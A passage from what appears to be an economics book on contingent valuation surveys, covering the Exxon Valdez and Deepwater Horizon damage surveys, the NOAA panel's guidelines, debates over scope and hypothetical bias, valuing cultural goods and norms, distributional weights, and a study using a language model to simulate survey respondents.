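The original report to the state used $2.8 billion. Even that is about 700 times a rival team's $4 million estimate for lost recreation in the Sound, which Richard Carson cites in *Contingent Valuation: A Practical Alternative when Prices Aren't Available* (2012). Exxon paid $1 billion in damages and restitution to settle the government claims, and had also spent more than $2 billion responding to the spill and restoring the area. The Coast Guard later introduced a similar escort programme, and one of the escort ships pushed a tanker away when the tanker was about 100 feet from the rocks.

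The follow-up questions show how hard it is to get people to value exactly what the interviewer describes. About half the respondents had imagined a future spill that would do more or less damage than the Exxon Valdez, and a third doubted that the ships would prevent most of it. Others objected that Exxon should pay the whole cost. Carson and colleagues estimated that correcting for all three problems would raise the median from $30 to $48. The answers were at least stable, since a different organisation repeated the survey two years later and got almost identical results.

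### From 2,000 birds to 200,000

Exxon hired its own economists. One of their experiments became the best-known evidence against the method, and *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports it in full. Migratory birds were dying after landing in ponds of waste oil in the central United States, and wire nets over the ponds could save them. The researchers asked shoppers at two malls in Georgia the most their household would pay for the nets. They told some that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000 and others 200,000.

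| Birds saved | Usable answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 |

So a household would pay 4 cents a bird to save 2,000 birds, but less than 0.05 cents a bird to save 200,000. William Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test. A companion study on preventing either small oil spills or all spills gave similar results but drew much less attention.

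The survey was much rougher than Alaska's. Shoppers filled in a questionnaire in 10 to 12 minutes and named a figure instead of voting. The researchers excluded 29% of the responses, mostly because people gave no figure or answered zero in protest at some part of the question. Given the spread of the remaining answers, the true mean could be as much as $37 higher for 200,000 birds than for 2,000, which would still be a small rise for a hundred times as many birds.

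The questionnaire also described 2,000 birds as much less than 1% of the population and 200,000 as about 2%, so both numbers may have seemed tiny. That could explain why people gave similar answers. But if a change of wording can lead people to ignore a difference of 198,000 birds, their answers are a poor basis for damages.

### The NOAA panel

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to write rules for assessing damage from oil spills. It appointed a panel of six, chaired by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, to decide whether contingent valuation was good enough to use. According to *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, a paper by Carson, Desvousges, Jerry Hausman, Peter Diamond and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman testified for oil and chemical companies.

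The panel's verdict, which Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, set out, was that a careful survey could be "the starting point of a judicial process of damage assessment". They expected people to overstate what they would pay, and proposed strict guidelines to offset this. Their main recommendations were to:

- interview a random sample, preferably in person, and keep the number who decline low;
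- ask people to vote on a programme at a stated cost, since naming a high figure in answer to an open question is a free way to make a point;
- measure willingness to pay instead of willingness to accept, and choose the more cautious design when in doubt;
- remind people, just before the vote, of similar resources that remain undamaged and of other things they could do with the money;
- allow people not to vote, ask why they voted as they did, and check that they understood and believed the description.

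The panel considered a survey unreliable if, among other faults, its answers showed "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult". This criterion led to the scope test, which checks that people value a larger amount of a good at least as highly as a smaller amount contained in it. The panel wanted researchers to ask separate groups about the two amounts, because someone who sees both can easily give a higher figure for the larger one just to be consistent.

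The report did not specify how much responsiveness would be adequate. It also suggested that the government produce standard valuations for a few reference spills, so that people in later surveys would only have to say whether they would pay more or less to prevent a new spill than a reference one. Market researchers had found that surveys predict relative demand better than absolute demand.

### The Deepwater Horizon survey

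In 2010 BP's Deepwater Horizon well released about 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The government's valuation team included Carson and several others from the Exxon Valdez survey, and Kevin Boyle, who had worked on the birds study. The team spent more than three years designing a survey. Between October 2013 and July 2014, interviewers questioned 3,656 adults at home. The response rate was 48%, much lower than in 1991.

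Respondents were told to assume that another such spill would happen within 15 years, and they voted on a programme that would prevent the damage. Some read about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. The others also read about harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles.

| One-time tax | Yes, smaller set of injuries | Yes, larger set of injuries |
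|---|---|---|
| $15 | 52.2% | 57.7% |
| $65 | 43.5% | 48.8% |
| $135 | 35.6% | 38.0% |
| $265 | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| $435 | 24.2% | 28.1% |

Support fell as the tax rose, and at every tax level more people voted for the programme that prevented more damage. The researchers estimated that households would pay an average of at least $136 to prevent the smaller set of injuries and $153 to prevent the larger. Multiplying $153 by 112.6 million households gives $17.2 billion. BP settled in 2016 for $20.8 billion, of which $8.8 billion was for natural resources. Because the negotiations are confidential, we cannot tell how much the survey affected the settlement.

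The method from the town example reproduces the $153 almost exactly. About $122 of it comes from the 28.1% who voted yes at $435. If the highest tax in the survey had been $265, the same votes would have given a mean of about $105. The median household would pay roughly $58, so a referendum on a tax of $153 would have failed badly. The $17.2 billion therefore depends on a minority who said they would pay a lot, and on whether they would actually have paid it.

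The survey narrowly passed the scope test. The $17 gap between the two means is 1.8 times its standard error, which would be weak evidence on its own, but the pattern at all five tax levels supports it. Economic theory predicts that people who care about the Gulf will value the larger set more highly, but not how much value the dolphins, corals and turtles should add, so $17 could be right or far too little.

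### Saying and paying

Diamond and Hausman argued against contingent valuation in *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?* (1994), and Hausman did so again in *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless* (2012). One complaint is that people overstate what they would pay, which economists call hypothetical bias. *Behavioral Anomalies in Contingent Values and Actual Choices* quotes Hausman as writing that "what people say is different from what they do".

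Experiments partly support him. In a Norwegian study that Arrow and colleagues describe, people said they would pay significantly more to join an environmental organisation than they paid when given the chance. In Montana, researchers asked one group whether they would give money to keep water flowing in two rivers, and asked another group to give it on the spot. More people promised than gave, but the donors gave about as much as the others had promised. Boyle's foreword to the 2010 edition of Desvousges and colleagues cites a review of 28 studies comparing hypothetical with cash transactions, which found a median overstatement of 35%.

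But a donation is a poor standard for judging a survey about a public good. Someone who wants the rivers to flow can encourage the charity by promising to give, then leave the giving to others when it asks for money. The promise may exaggerate what the rivers are worth to them, and free riding makes the donation too small, so the rivers' actual value to them may lie anywhere between the amount promised and the amount given.

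A compulsory tax avoids this problem. Carson and Theodore Groves, of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms, showed in 2007 when a survey vote is incentive compatible, meaning that honest reporting serves each person's own interest. Suppose a yes vote raises the chance that the government adopts a programme by d. If the programme is worth v to a respondent and would cost her t in tax, a yes instead of a no changes her expected gain by

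d × (v − t).

If d is positive, she does best to vote yes when v is greater than t and no when it is less, as in a real referendum. If she thinks the survey will be ignored, d is zero and she has no reason to care how she votes. If she thinks she will never have to pay, t is zero and she should vote yes to anything she values at all. Economists use the term consequentiality for a respondent's belief that their answer may affect what is done and what they pay. To encourage this belief, the Deepwater Horizon team sent each household a letter from the US Department of Commerce before the interview.

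The formula also explains why asking a second question can distort answers. A respondent who accepts a tax of $30 and is then asked about $60 may suspect that the government would waste the difference, or that she can bargain. Carson and colleagues acknowledged that their second round of votes probably lowered the estimate for this reason.

Carson concludes from such results that answers to a good survey "can reasonably be treated as revealed economic behavior". That conclusion is too strong. The proof shows that an honest vote is best for a respondent with the right beliefs, but researchers cannot make people hold those beliefs. And d is small when thousands of others vote, so the respondent gains little by thinking hard about her answer. Even a weak wish to please the interviewer could outweigh her interest in answering accurately.

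Researchers also try to reduce overstatement by warning respondents beforehand that people tend to exaggerate, a technique known as cheap talk, or by asking those who vote yes how sure they are. But nobody can confirm that these corrections work for nonuse values, because no real payments exist for comparison. The panel suggested testing the method on real local referendums, where researchers could compare survey answers with votes on an actual tax.

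Even good surveys probably produce some overstatement, but the experiments suggest it is moderate. If the Deepwater Horizon respondents exaggerated by 35%, their true total would be about $12.8 billion instead of $17.2 billion. The panel warned against applying such corrections mechanically. This example shows only that a typical bias would not reduce a large value to a trivial one.

### How much the amount of the good should matter

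Hausman considers insensitivity to the size of the good harder to fix than hypothetical bias. He and Diamond wanted surveys to pass a more demanding check than the scope test. In an adding-up test, the value of a whole programme must equal the value of one part plus the value of the rest to people who already have that part:

WTP(morning and afternoon) = WTP(morning) + WTP(afternoon, once the morning is quiet and paid for).

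Suppose a household would pay 80 for a whole quiet Sunday and 50 for a quiet morning. Once it has paid for the morning, it should be willing to pay exactly 30 more for the afternoon. A household that has no quiet at all might pay 45 for the afternoon alone. These answers are consistent, even though 50 and 45 add up to more than 80, because a household that has bought the morning has less money left and already has some quiet.

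Carson uses the same reasoning to answer a related complaint about the method, that people value a good less when it comes later in a list. Such effects can be large even if everyone answers perfectly. This defence explains many odd-looking results, but not the results for birds. Saving the first 2,000 birds may well be worth more than saving the next 2,000, but it is hard to believe that saving the first 2,000 is worth $80 and saving the next 198,000 is worth almost nothing.

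In 1994, Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed an adding-up test. Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train ran such a test in 2015, using a survey on cleaning up a river and a lake. The values of the separate parts added up to much more than the value of the whole. John Whitehead replied that yes votes in their data did not fall steadily as the cost rose, and that many people still voted yes at the highest cost. With such data, the estimated mean depends heavily on the statistical method, and with most of the alternatives he tried, the difference between the sum and the whole was no longer significant. His reply weakens the evidence against such surveys but provides little evidence for them, since estimates that vary so much can hardly show that the parts do add up.

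The test is also hard to run fairly. To value the afternoon correctly, respondents must imagine that they already have a quiet morning and have paid for it. Boyle makes a similar point about ordinary scope tests. Shoppers can compare a small packet with a large one, but a respondent in such a test sees only one amount.

A more recent survey shows that the evidence is still mixed. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) reproduces estimates from a 2023 study by Vossler and colleagues, who asked households in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins to vote on improvements to water quality. The water quality scale ran from Level 1, the natural state, to Level 6, extreme degradation. The table shows mean willingness to pay per year for five years.

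| Improvement | Own watershed | A different watershed | Whole region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every area rises by one level | $316 | $165 | $300 |
| Every area reaches at least Level 3 | $217 | $95 | $207 |
| Every area reaches at least Level 2 | $492 | $225 | $463 |

People would pay more than twice as much to reach Level 2 as to reach Level 3, so they clearly responded to water quality. They would also pay more for the water near their homes. But they would pay no more for the whole region than for their own watershed, a small part of it. Cleaner water elsewhere evidently has some value to them, since they would pay between $95 and $225 for a different watershed by itself. They may have doubted that any programme could clean up the whole region, or paid little attention to its size.

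Answers to well-designed surveys therefore do not always ignore the amount of the good. People respond when the larger amount differs in kind, as when the damage includes dolphins and turtles, or when the water becomes noticeably cleaner. The charge that they ignore the amount is stronger when only a number or an area changes. Passing a scope test shows only that answers change with the amount, not that they change by as much as they should, so a survey can pass and still give the wrong value.

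### Approval and invented answers

In 1992 Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch argued that this insensitivity arises because people who answer these surveys are buying moral satisfaction. Supporting a good cause makes respondents feel better, and saving 2,000 birds may feel as good as saving 200,000. Kahneman had earlier found that people would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than the lakes in one region. Other economists call the feeling a "warm glow". They point out that survey answers resemble charitable donations, in that most people give nothing to most causes but a fair amount to the few they support.

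Arrow and colleagues thought this could be very damaging. The satisfaction may be real, but it comes from the act of giving, so an oil company that kills birds does not owe people compensation for that satisfaction. The effect also makes totals misleading, because a household might agree to pay $50 to prevent any one environmental accident but could not pay $50 for each of the hundreds that an interviewer might describe.

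The Exxon Valdez respondents seem to have weighed what they would get against what they would give up. Support halved as the cost rose from $10 to $120, whereas cost should have made little difference if they had only been expressing approval. Richer people were willing to pay more, and only 3 of the 1,043 respondents agreed to an amount above 2% of their income. People who thought the escort ships would work were willing to pay much more than those who expected them to fail.

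The evidence from the Gulf gives more reason for doubt. Support for the larger programme fell only from 58% at a tax of $15 to 28% at $435, which is 29 times as much. Some of those who accepted $435 may have been wealthy people who care about the sea, and others may have been voting against oil spills in general. Attitudes can also lower the estimate. Almost one in five Exxon Valdez respondents volunteered that the oil companies should pay, and many of them voted no for that reason. The survey's final figure mixes values with approval and protest, and researchers can only partly separate them.

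Hausman's most radical claim is that respondents are often "essentially inventing their answers on the fly". One piece of evidence is that people demand far more to give up a good than they would pay to get it. Another is that the values they state change with how the question is asked.

Carson replies that economic theory predicts both results. The gap between what people would pay for a good and what they would accept to give it up should be large when they cannot buy a substitute, as may be true of an unspoilt coastline. *From Exxon to BP* (Kling, Phaneuf and Zhao, 2012) adds that the gap tends to widen when the theory accounts for how decisions unfold over time. A review of many experiments found similar gaps whether or not real money was involved. Open questions and votes reward different answers, so economists should expect them to give different figures.

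This shows that inconsistent answers are not peculiar to surveys, but it does not show that respondents had a value in mind before the interview. Most people had probably never considered what they would pay for escort ships in Alaska. The near-identical results two years apart are evidence against pure invention, because random answers would not produce the same fall in support each time. People more likely work out an answer during the interview from fairly stable attitudes, in which case their answers would depend heavily on the details of the description.

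### The method in research and government

Hausman concluded in 2012 that contingent valuation should have "zero weight in public decision-making" until researchers solve these problems. In *From Hopeless to Curious?* (2013), Haab, Interis and colleagues accused him of reviewing the evidence selectively, though they did not claim to have settled the debate in the method's favour.

Governments have not followed his advice. Regulations under Superfund, the US law on cleaning up hazardous waste, explicitly recognise the method, as the Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* explains. The EPA used it to estimate the benefits of the Clean Water Act, and its 2024 guidelines still include stated preference methods. Economists have carried out thousands of these surveys in more than 130 countries, but the OECD observes that the method remains controversial.

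Researchers have also applied the method to things other than oil spills. In *Willingness to Pay for Basic Research*, Catalano, Florio and Giffoni (2016) surveyed 1,022 students about the Large Hadron Collider, following the NOAA guidelines as closely as they could, and estimated that the students would pay an average of €7.70 each. Other economists have valued cultural sites in a similar way.

The main change in research practice has been a move towards choice experiments, in which people choose among several versions of a programme that differ in cost and content. This makes differences in amount easier to notice. Boyle cites evidence that people's answers are more sensitive to scope in these experiments, but that they may also overstate their willingness to pay by more.

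By 2026 economists had a standard way to judge a survey without knowing the true value. Alexander and Kling list its main questions, including whether the description is clear, answers change as theory predicts, different measures agree, and stated values match real payments. They think these tests are useful enough to apply to language models' answers. They also stress that coherent answers can still be wrong, which applies to people as well as models.

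Diamond and Hausman would rather leave the decision to Congress or to experts. Carson objects that leaving a loss out of the analysis in effect values it at zero, while banning the activity that might cause it gives it an unlimited value. A survey can improve on both when the values being compared are far enough apart. Even if the Exxon Valdez respondents exaggerated tenfold, their loss would still be $280 million, or 70 times the estimate for lost recreation. But if a programme costs $15 billion, a survey that values it at $17.2 billion gives a government little reason to adopt it, because a slightly different range of taxes in the questionnaire could have put the value below the cost.

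## Surveys about culture, norms and institutions

The dispute over contingent valuation was mostly about oil spills and rivers, but economists have also used the method to value theatres, monuments, physics laboratories and a farming tradition. These surveys face extra difficulties. Few people can say how their country would differ with a quarter less theatre, though most can picture a beach with or without oil on it. Some people refuse to put a price on a shrine, and others give the answer they think their neighbours would want to hear.

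### A theatre that most Danes had never visited

In the early 1990s the Danish state paid more than 80% of the budget of the Royal Theatre in Copenhagen, which stages opera, ballet and plays. Only about 7% of Danes had been there in the past year, and more than two-thirds had never been. Hansen (1997), in *The Willingness-to-Pay for the Royal Theatre in Copenhagen as a Public Good*, estimated that ticket buyers valued their visits at about 42 million kroner a year more than they paid. The subsidy was 266 million, so it could be worthwhile only if the theatre also benefited people in other ways. They might enjoy its broadcasts, take pride in its ballet or want future generations to have it.

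In autumn 1993, interviewers asked 1,843 people, mostly by telephone, what was the most they would pay in tax each year to keep the theatre going. They told a randomly chosen half that taxpayers already paid about 60 kroner each.

| | Told about the 60 kroner | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer | 79 kroner | 259 kroner |
| Median answer | 60 kroner | 60 kroner |
| Mean among people who did not visit | 68 kroner | 232 kroner |
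| Could not answer | 8% | 37% |
| Answered zero | 16% | 21% |

Multiplying the median by the number of taxpayers gives 270 million kroner, almost exactly the subsidy. Hansen concluded that Danes were willing to pay at least as much as the theatre received.

But 45% of those who had heard the figure of 60 kroner repeated it. The other half of the sample were not told the figure and had the same median, which suggests that the median did not depend on hearing it. That median leaves out the 37% who could not answer, though. If we count them as zeros, much as the Exxon Valdez team counted "not sure" as a no, 58% of this half would pay nothing and the median falls to zero. The survey is good evidence that many people who never go to the theatre want it to exist, but poor evidence of how much they would pay.

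### Particle physics and mountain grazing

The Large Hadron Collider is even further from most people's lives. When Catalano and colleagues surveyed students about it, the answers depended heavily on the payment schedule. Only 14% would pay €30 at once, but 43% would pay a tax of €2 a year for 30 years. The yearly tax adds up to €60, and costs more than €30 in today's money at any interest rate below about 5%. Some students may have been short of cash, but many probably thought of €2 as trivial and did not add up the payments.

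Florio and Giffoni (2020), in *A contingent valuation experiment about future particle accelerators at CERN*, asked a representative sample of 1,005 French adults about extra tax for a new accelerator at CERN, the European laboratory that runs the Collider. Of the answers they used, 48.5% were zero. They calculated the mean in three ways:

| Method | Mean per person per year |
|---|---|
| Fitted bell curve, which allows negative values | €3.97 |
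| Average of the highest amounts people named | €13.47 |
| Fitted curve with a spike at zero and no negative values | €16.93 |

The highest figure is more than four times the lowest, though all three come from the same interviews. The choice between the two curves depends partly on whether anyone would pay to prevent the accelerator. Florio and Giffoni think that people who dislike such a good can usually ignore it, but C cannot ignore a quiet-Sunday rule.

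Even €3.97 is more than the €2.70 a year that French adults were already paying for CERN. However, that €2.70 supports the existing laboratory, and the new accelerator would cost about €24 billion to build. Respondents had also just read a two-page description of CERN and watched a short film about it, which CERN had helped to prepare. More than half of them had not heard of CERN before.

A study of cattle grazing in the Australian Alps comes closer to valuing a custom. Michael Lockwood and colleagues sent out 702 questionnaires in the 1990s, according to Noonan's review *Contingent Valuation and Cultural Resources* (2003). They asked half the recipients what they would pay to stop the grazing, and the other half what they would pay to continue it with less damage to the environment. The means were $30 for stopping and $73 for continuing. Some of the $73 may have been for the reduced damage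 rather than for the tradition.

Noonan collected 129 estimates from 65 studies of cultural goods. The mean values averaged $43 in 2002 dollars and ranged from $0 to $305. The average was only $27 where researchers had told people what the good cost, which fits the Copenhagen result. None of his nine topics, which included museums, libraries and sports, was a language, a legal system or a rule of behaviour. *Drivers of heritage value*, Eppink's later review of heritage studies, also found mostly tangible heritage. Economists therefore know much more about what people would pay for old buildings than about what they would pay for norms.

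### Describing a definite change

A survey can measure the value of a good only if respondents know what they would get for their money. The Kansas Arts Commission asked residents what they would pay for "an increase in the amount of arts activity in your local area". Noonan observes that the question gave no further detail. One resident may have imagined a new concert hall and another a few more paintings in the library, and they would then be valuing different things.

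Stating a change as a percentage does not help respondents much. Bille (2024), who ran the Royal Theatre survey some thirty years earlier under the name Hansen, reviews the field in *The values of cultural goods and cultural capital externalities*. She cites a Polish study in which people would pay about the same for 25% more theatre as for 50% more. They may not have cared about the difference, or they may not have known what either increase would do for them.

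Danish surveys support the second explanation, at least for people who do not go to the theatre. *The Benefits and Attractiveness of Local Theatres* (2024) reports that the type of local theatre affected the benefits that visitors saw in it, but made no difference to non-visitors. In focus groups for a related survey, most participants were willing to contribute to keep a local theatre or museum open, but could not connect the amount they would contribute to any particular change in what it offered.

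Bille suggests that such people are contributing to something they regard as shared, rather than buying a benefit for themselves. In a separate chapter, Bille concedes that this is only one interpretation. If it is right, their answers still show support for the theatre, but a government cannot use them to choose between 25% and 50% more of it.

Old buildings suit the method better, because an interviewer can describe a castle with and without repairs. Hansen gave people similarly definite alternatives by asking them to imagine the Royal Theatre continuing or closing. She argued that the theatre could not be cut in half, since half an orchestra cannot play the great works. The answers may therefore help a government decide whether to close the theatre, but not whether to cut its budget by a tenth.

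Norms are harder to describe. "A more polite workplace" is as vague as the Kansas question. An interviewer could instead ask about a rule against sending emails after six o'clock, with a stated penalty. People would then understand what they were valuing, but they would be valuing the rule rather than politeness, and colleagues can obey the rule without being any more polite.

### Refusing to name a price

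Someone who says they would pay nothing may not care about the good, or may object to the survey or the tax. Economists call answers given in objection protest answers, and often leave them out. Suppose researchers ask 100 households what they would pay to preserve a shrine. 86 households give amounts that average 50, and 14 refuse to answer in money. Leaving out the 14 gives a mean of 50, and counting them as zeros gives 43. But if they refuse because no sum could make up for losing the shrine, both figures are too low, because the households' total loss has no finite value.

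In their survey valuing CERN, Florio and Giffoni left out 29 people who would pay nothing because they opposed government-funded programmes or international organisations. CERN is an international organisation that governments fund, so these people were giving their opinion of what the survey was valuing. In a survey about seabirds, such views might have little to do with the birds. Leaving out so few people made little difference to the mean, but the same practice could remove most of the opposition in a survey about a parliament or an official language.

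Refusals were much more common in Shiraz, an Iranian city with many historic sites. Ardeshiri, Etminani-Ghasrodashti and colleagues (2019), in *Conservation or deterioration in heritage sites*, interviewed 489 residents, who each voted six times on a yearly levy to keep a historical site, a religious site or a garden in its current condition. The levy ranged from about $3 to $77, and the sample's average household income was about $1,060 a year. A statistical model divided the residents into five groups.

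| How the group voted | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| Accepted any levy for any site | 22.7% |
| Refused every levy | 13.9% |
| Accepted any levy for historical sites and none for other sites | 7.4% |
| Refused every levy for religious sites, but weighed the cost for others | 36.8% |
| Weighed the cost for every kind of site | 19.2% |

Only about one person in five compared costs and benefits throughout, as the theory assumes. Among the others, those who accepted every levy may have valued the sites at more than $77 a year, and those who refused every levy may have been unable to afford $3, so their answers were not necessarily protests. Ardeshiri and colleagues argue that researchers should keep these people in the analysis, because leaving them out can bias the estimate in either direction.

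Some people refuse because they hold a sacred value, which they will not trade for money. For *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues showed Israeli settlers and Palestinians hypothetical peace deals. Among people who considered the land or rights at stake sacred, adding money to a deal made them angrier. They were less opposed if the other side also gave up something it held sacred.

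This is a serious problem for willingness to accept, because economists normally assume adding money to an offer cannot make it worse. If C kept Sunday as a holy day and the street wanted to hold a market on it, offering him 40 could insult him. But the deals in the study were hypothetical, and a person may call something priceless and still give it up when the alternative is bad enough. Researchers can ask people why they refuse and report how many gave each reason, instead of converting every refusal into a sum of money.

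### Hidden opinions and mistaken beliefs

Preference falsification is the economist Timur Kuran's term for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In the quiet-Sunday example, A lied to pay less, whereas in the cases Kuran describes in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), people lie to avoid disapproval, which can sustain a norm that most of them dislike.

Suppose seven of the ten people in an office want to end the custom of meeting in the pub on Fridays. One of them would complain only if one colleague already had, another only if two had, and so on up to seven. Nobody complains first, so everyone seems content. If a newcomer then complains, the first of the seven joins in, then the second, until all seven have complained. An interviewer who asked them in front of their colleagues a week earlier would have found no opposition.

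People can also be wrong about what others think. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott studied 500 young married men in Riyadh, at a time when Saudi husbands usually had the final say on whether their wives worked. In private, 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters underestimated how many of the other men in their session agreed.

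The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure. Every man could choose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service.

| | Not told the true figure | Told the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Men who signed their wives up | 23% | 32% |
| Wives who had applied for a job outside the home some months later | 6% | 16% |
| Wives who had been interviewed for one | 1% | 6% |

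The rise in the number of wives actually working outside the home was small and not statistically significant, but one piece of information changed what many of these couples did. An economist who looked only at their earlier behaviour would have overestimated how much the men wanted to keep the old norm.

Survey researchers can use a list experiment to reduce the pressure to lie. One random group sees three harmless statements, and another sees the same three plus a sensitive one. People say only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.5, about 70% of people agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody has had to say whether they do. This method estimates the share of people who hold an opinion, but not what they would pay to act on it.

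But privacy does not correct mistaken beliefs. A husband might honestly say he would pay to keep the old norm, but only because he expects other men to look down on him if his wife works. His answer would change if he learned what they really thought. The interviewer could tell him first, as the researchers in Riyadh did, but that might weaken the norm the survey was meant to value.

### Paying to keep a custom or accepting money to lose it

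Danes already had the Royal Theatre, so the proper measure of their loss if it closed was the smallest payment they would accept to do without it. Hansen acknowledged this but asked what people would pay to keep the theatre, because other researchers had had disappointing results with questions about willingness to accept. The NOAA panel also recommended asking about willingness to pay.

Even perfectly consistent people can give different answers to the two questions. Suppose that someone has an amount of money m, and that their well-being is ln(m) without a custom and ln(m) + s with it. The most they would pay to gain the custom, p, and the least they would accept to lose it, r, satisfy

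ln(m − p) + s = ln(m) and ln(m + r) = ln(m) + s.

Together these give

r = p / (1 − p/m).

Someone who would pay 1% of their money for the custom would accept about 1.01% to lose it, so it hardly matters whether the interviewer asks what they would pay or what they would accept. Someone who would pay half their money would need twice what they would pay as compensation, and someone who would pay 90% would need ten times what they would pay. The gap is largest for the things that matter most to people, which may include their language and religion.

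This cannot explain large gaps for cheap goods. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990), Kahneman, Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some participants a coffee mug. The median owner wanted $7.12 to sell the mug, while the median buyer would pay $2.87. A common explanation is that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

A gap of this size could reverse the result of the Australian grazing study. If farmers have the right to graze cattle, opponents would have to buy them out. The $30 opponents would pay to stop the grazing is less than the $73 supporters would pay to keep the tradition, and supporters would probably demand even more to give it up. But if the public has a right to undamaged mountains, supporters must compensate opponents. The supporters' $73 would not be enough if opponents demanded more than 2.4 times the $30 they would pay,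 and the ratio for the mugs was about 2.5.

A survey cannot determine who has the right to decide whether a custom continues, so a government has to decide on legal or moral grounds who should pay whom before it adds up the answers. One argument for giving the right to those who benefit from the custom is that they have planned their lives around it. By that argument, a Saudi husband would have the right to decide whether his wife worked, and she would have to buy it from him.

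### Rich and poor respondents

In the formula above, p and r both double if m doubles and s stays the same. A person with twice as much money as another will therefore offer or demand twice as much for a custom that adds equally to both their lives.

In surveys of cultural goods, richer people also tend to offer more, so adding up the answers gives their tastes more influence. In France, willingness to pay for CERN rose with income. In Shiraz, the people who refused every levy tended to be poor, while those who would pay any levy for historical sites tended to be rich. In Copenhagen, the 20 people who offered more than 1,000 kroner had higher incomes than average. They made up 1.4% of those who gave an answer, but they raised the mean from 111 kroner to 154.

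Distributional weights are meant to correct this. An economist multiplies each person's gain or loss by a number that reflects how much an extra unit of money matters to that person. Suppose money matters twice as much to C as to A or B. With equal cost shares of 30, the net values of the quiet-Sunday rule were 50, 40 and −70, which sum to 20. The weighted values are 50, 40 and −140, which sum to −50, so the street should reject the rule.

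The case for weights is that most people benefit less from extra money the more they already have. If well-being depends on the logarithm of income, someone with half as much income as another person should get twice the weight. The British Treasury's *Green Book* (2022) uses a steeper formula that gives them about 2.5 times the weight. Leaving out weights also makes an assumption, that an extra 10 kroner matter as much to a millionaire as to a pensioner.

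One objection is that the result can depend on a weight that nobody knows precisely. In the quiet-Sunday example, any weight on C above 90/70, or about 1.29, reverses the decision. Under the logarithmic formula, C reaches that weight with an income only about 22% below that of A and B. Income is also an imperfect guide to need, because a single mother and a student with rich parents can have the same income.

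The economist Arnold Harberger objected in 1978 that weights can justify great waste. With a weight of 2 on C, the street's residents should approve a scheme that takes 100 from A and delivers only 51 to C. Taxes and benefits can usually help people on low incomes at a lower cost. But a government may not make those transfers, and a general benefit for the poor would not make up for C's particular loss.

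Weights also make the decision depend on who pays for the warden.

| Cost shares of A, B and C | Net values | Sum | Sum with double weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 30 | 50, 40, −70 | 20 | −50 |
| 45, 45, 0 | 35, 25, −40 | 20 | −20 |
| 65, 65, −40 | 15, 5, 0 | 20 | 20 |

In the last row A and B compensate C, so the rule passes whatever weight C has. When the winners can compensate the losers, doing so is better than arguing about weights. But with a national language or a system of courts, there are often too many losers to compensate, or they are too hard to identify. An economist can then report the total with and without weights, and the weight at which the decision changes. The residents could agree that C's weight is above 1.29 even if they disagree about whether it is 1.5 or 3.

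## Using AI to measure what people would give for a shared good

The Deepwater Horizon survey took more than three years to design and nine months to carry out. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer thousands of survey questions in a few days. They can also interview many people at once, or turn what someone writes about a shared good, such as quiet Sundays, into a number. Researchers have tried or proposed four uses for them, which measure different things and need different checks.

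| Role of the model | What it produces | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated respondent | A prediction of how people would answer | Ask real people the same questions |
| Adviser to a household | A recommendation to accept or refuse a cost | See whether the advice responds sensibly to price, amount and income |
| Interviewer | People's own answers, given in conversation | Assign people at random to different interviewers and compare the answers |
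| Translator | Numbers inferred from what a person has written | See whether the person later makes the choices that the numbers predict |

Simulated respondents and AI advisers can estimate what a household would give even if nobody has spoken to anyone in it, while AI interviewers and translators depend on what people choose to tell them.

### Simulated respondents

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, asked about 3,000 Americans to choose between the lives of fictional people. They wrote 28 stories, each a few paragraphs long, about a person's work, family, hobbies and death. They randomly varied details such as household income, age at death and whether the person had faced hardship at work, then showed the stories in pairs and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" They gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI,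 and told it to answer as an adult American. They had not yet published the human answers, so the model could not have learned them in training.

| Who made the two choices | How often they matched |
|---|---|
| Two different people | 61% |
| A person and GPT-5.4, answering at once | 66% |
| A person and GPT-5.4, after reasoning | 68% |
| The same person, four weeks apart | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 twice, answering at once | 92% |

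The model's choice thus predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. One reason is that people are inconsistent, as the 74% shows. After adjusting for this inconsistency, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that in an average pair, 80% of people truly prefer one life and 20% the other. They estimate that GPT-5.4 picked the majority's choice 86% of the time when it answered at once and 92% after reasoning, though both figures could be off by more than 20 points.

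Because income varied between the stories, the researchers could also calculate how much income a longer life or an easier job was worth. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, its choices valued longevity about 45% more than people's choices did, and avoiding hardship at work about 30% less. After reasoning, it overvalued both, by about 125% and 75% respectively. Reasoning made the model slightly better at predicting choices but worse at matching the amounts that an economist needs to add up.

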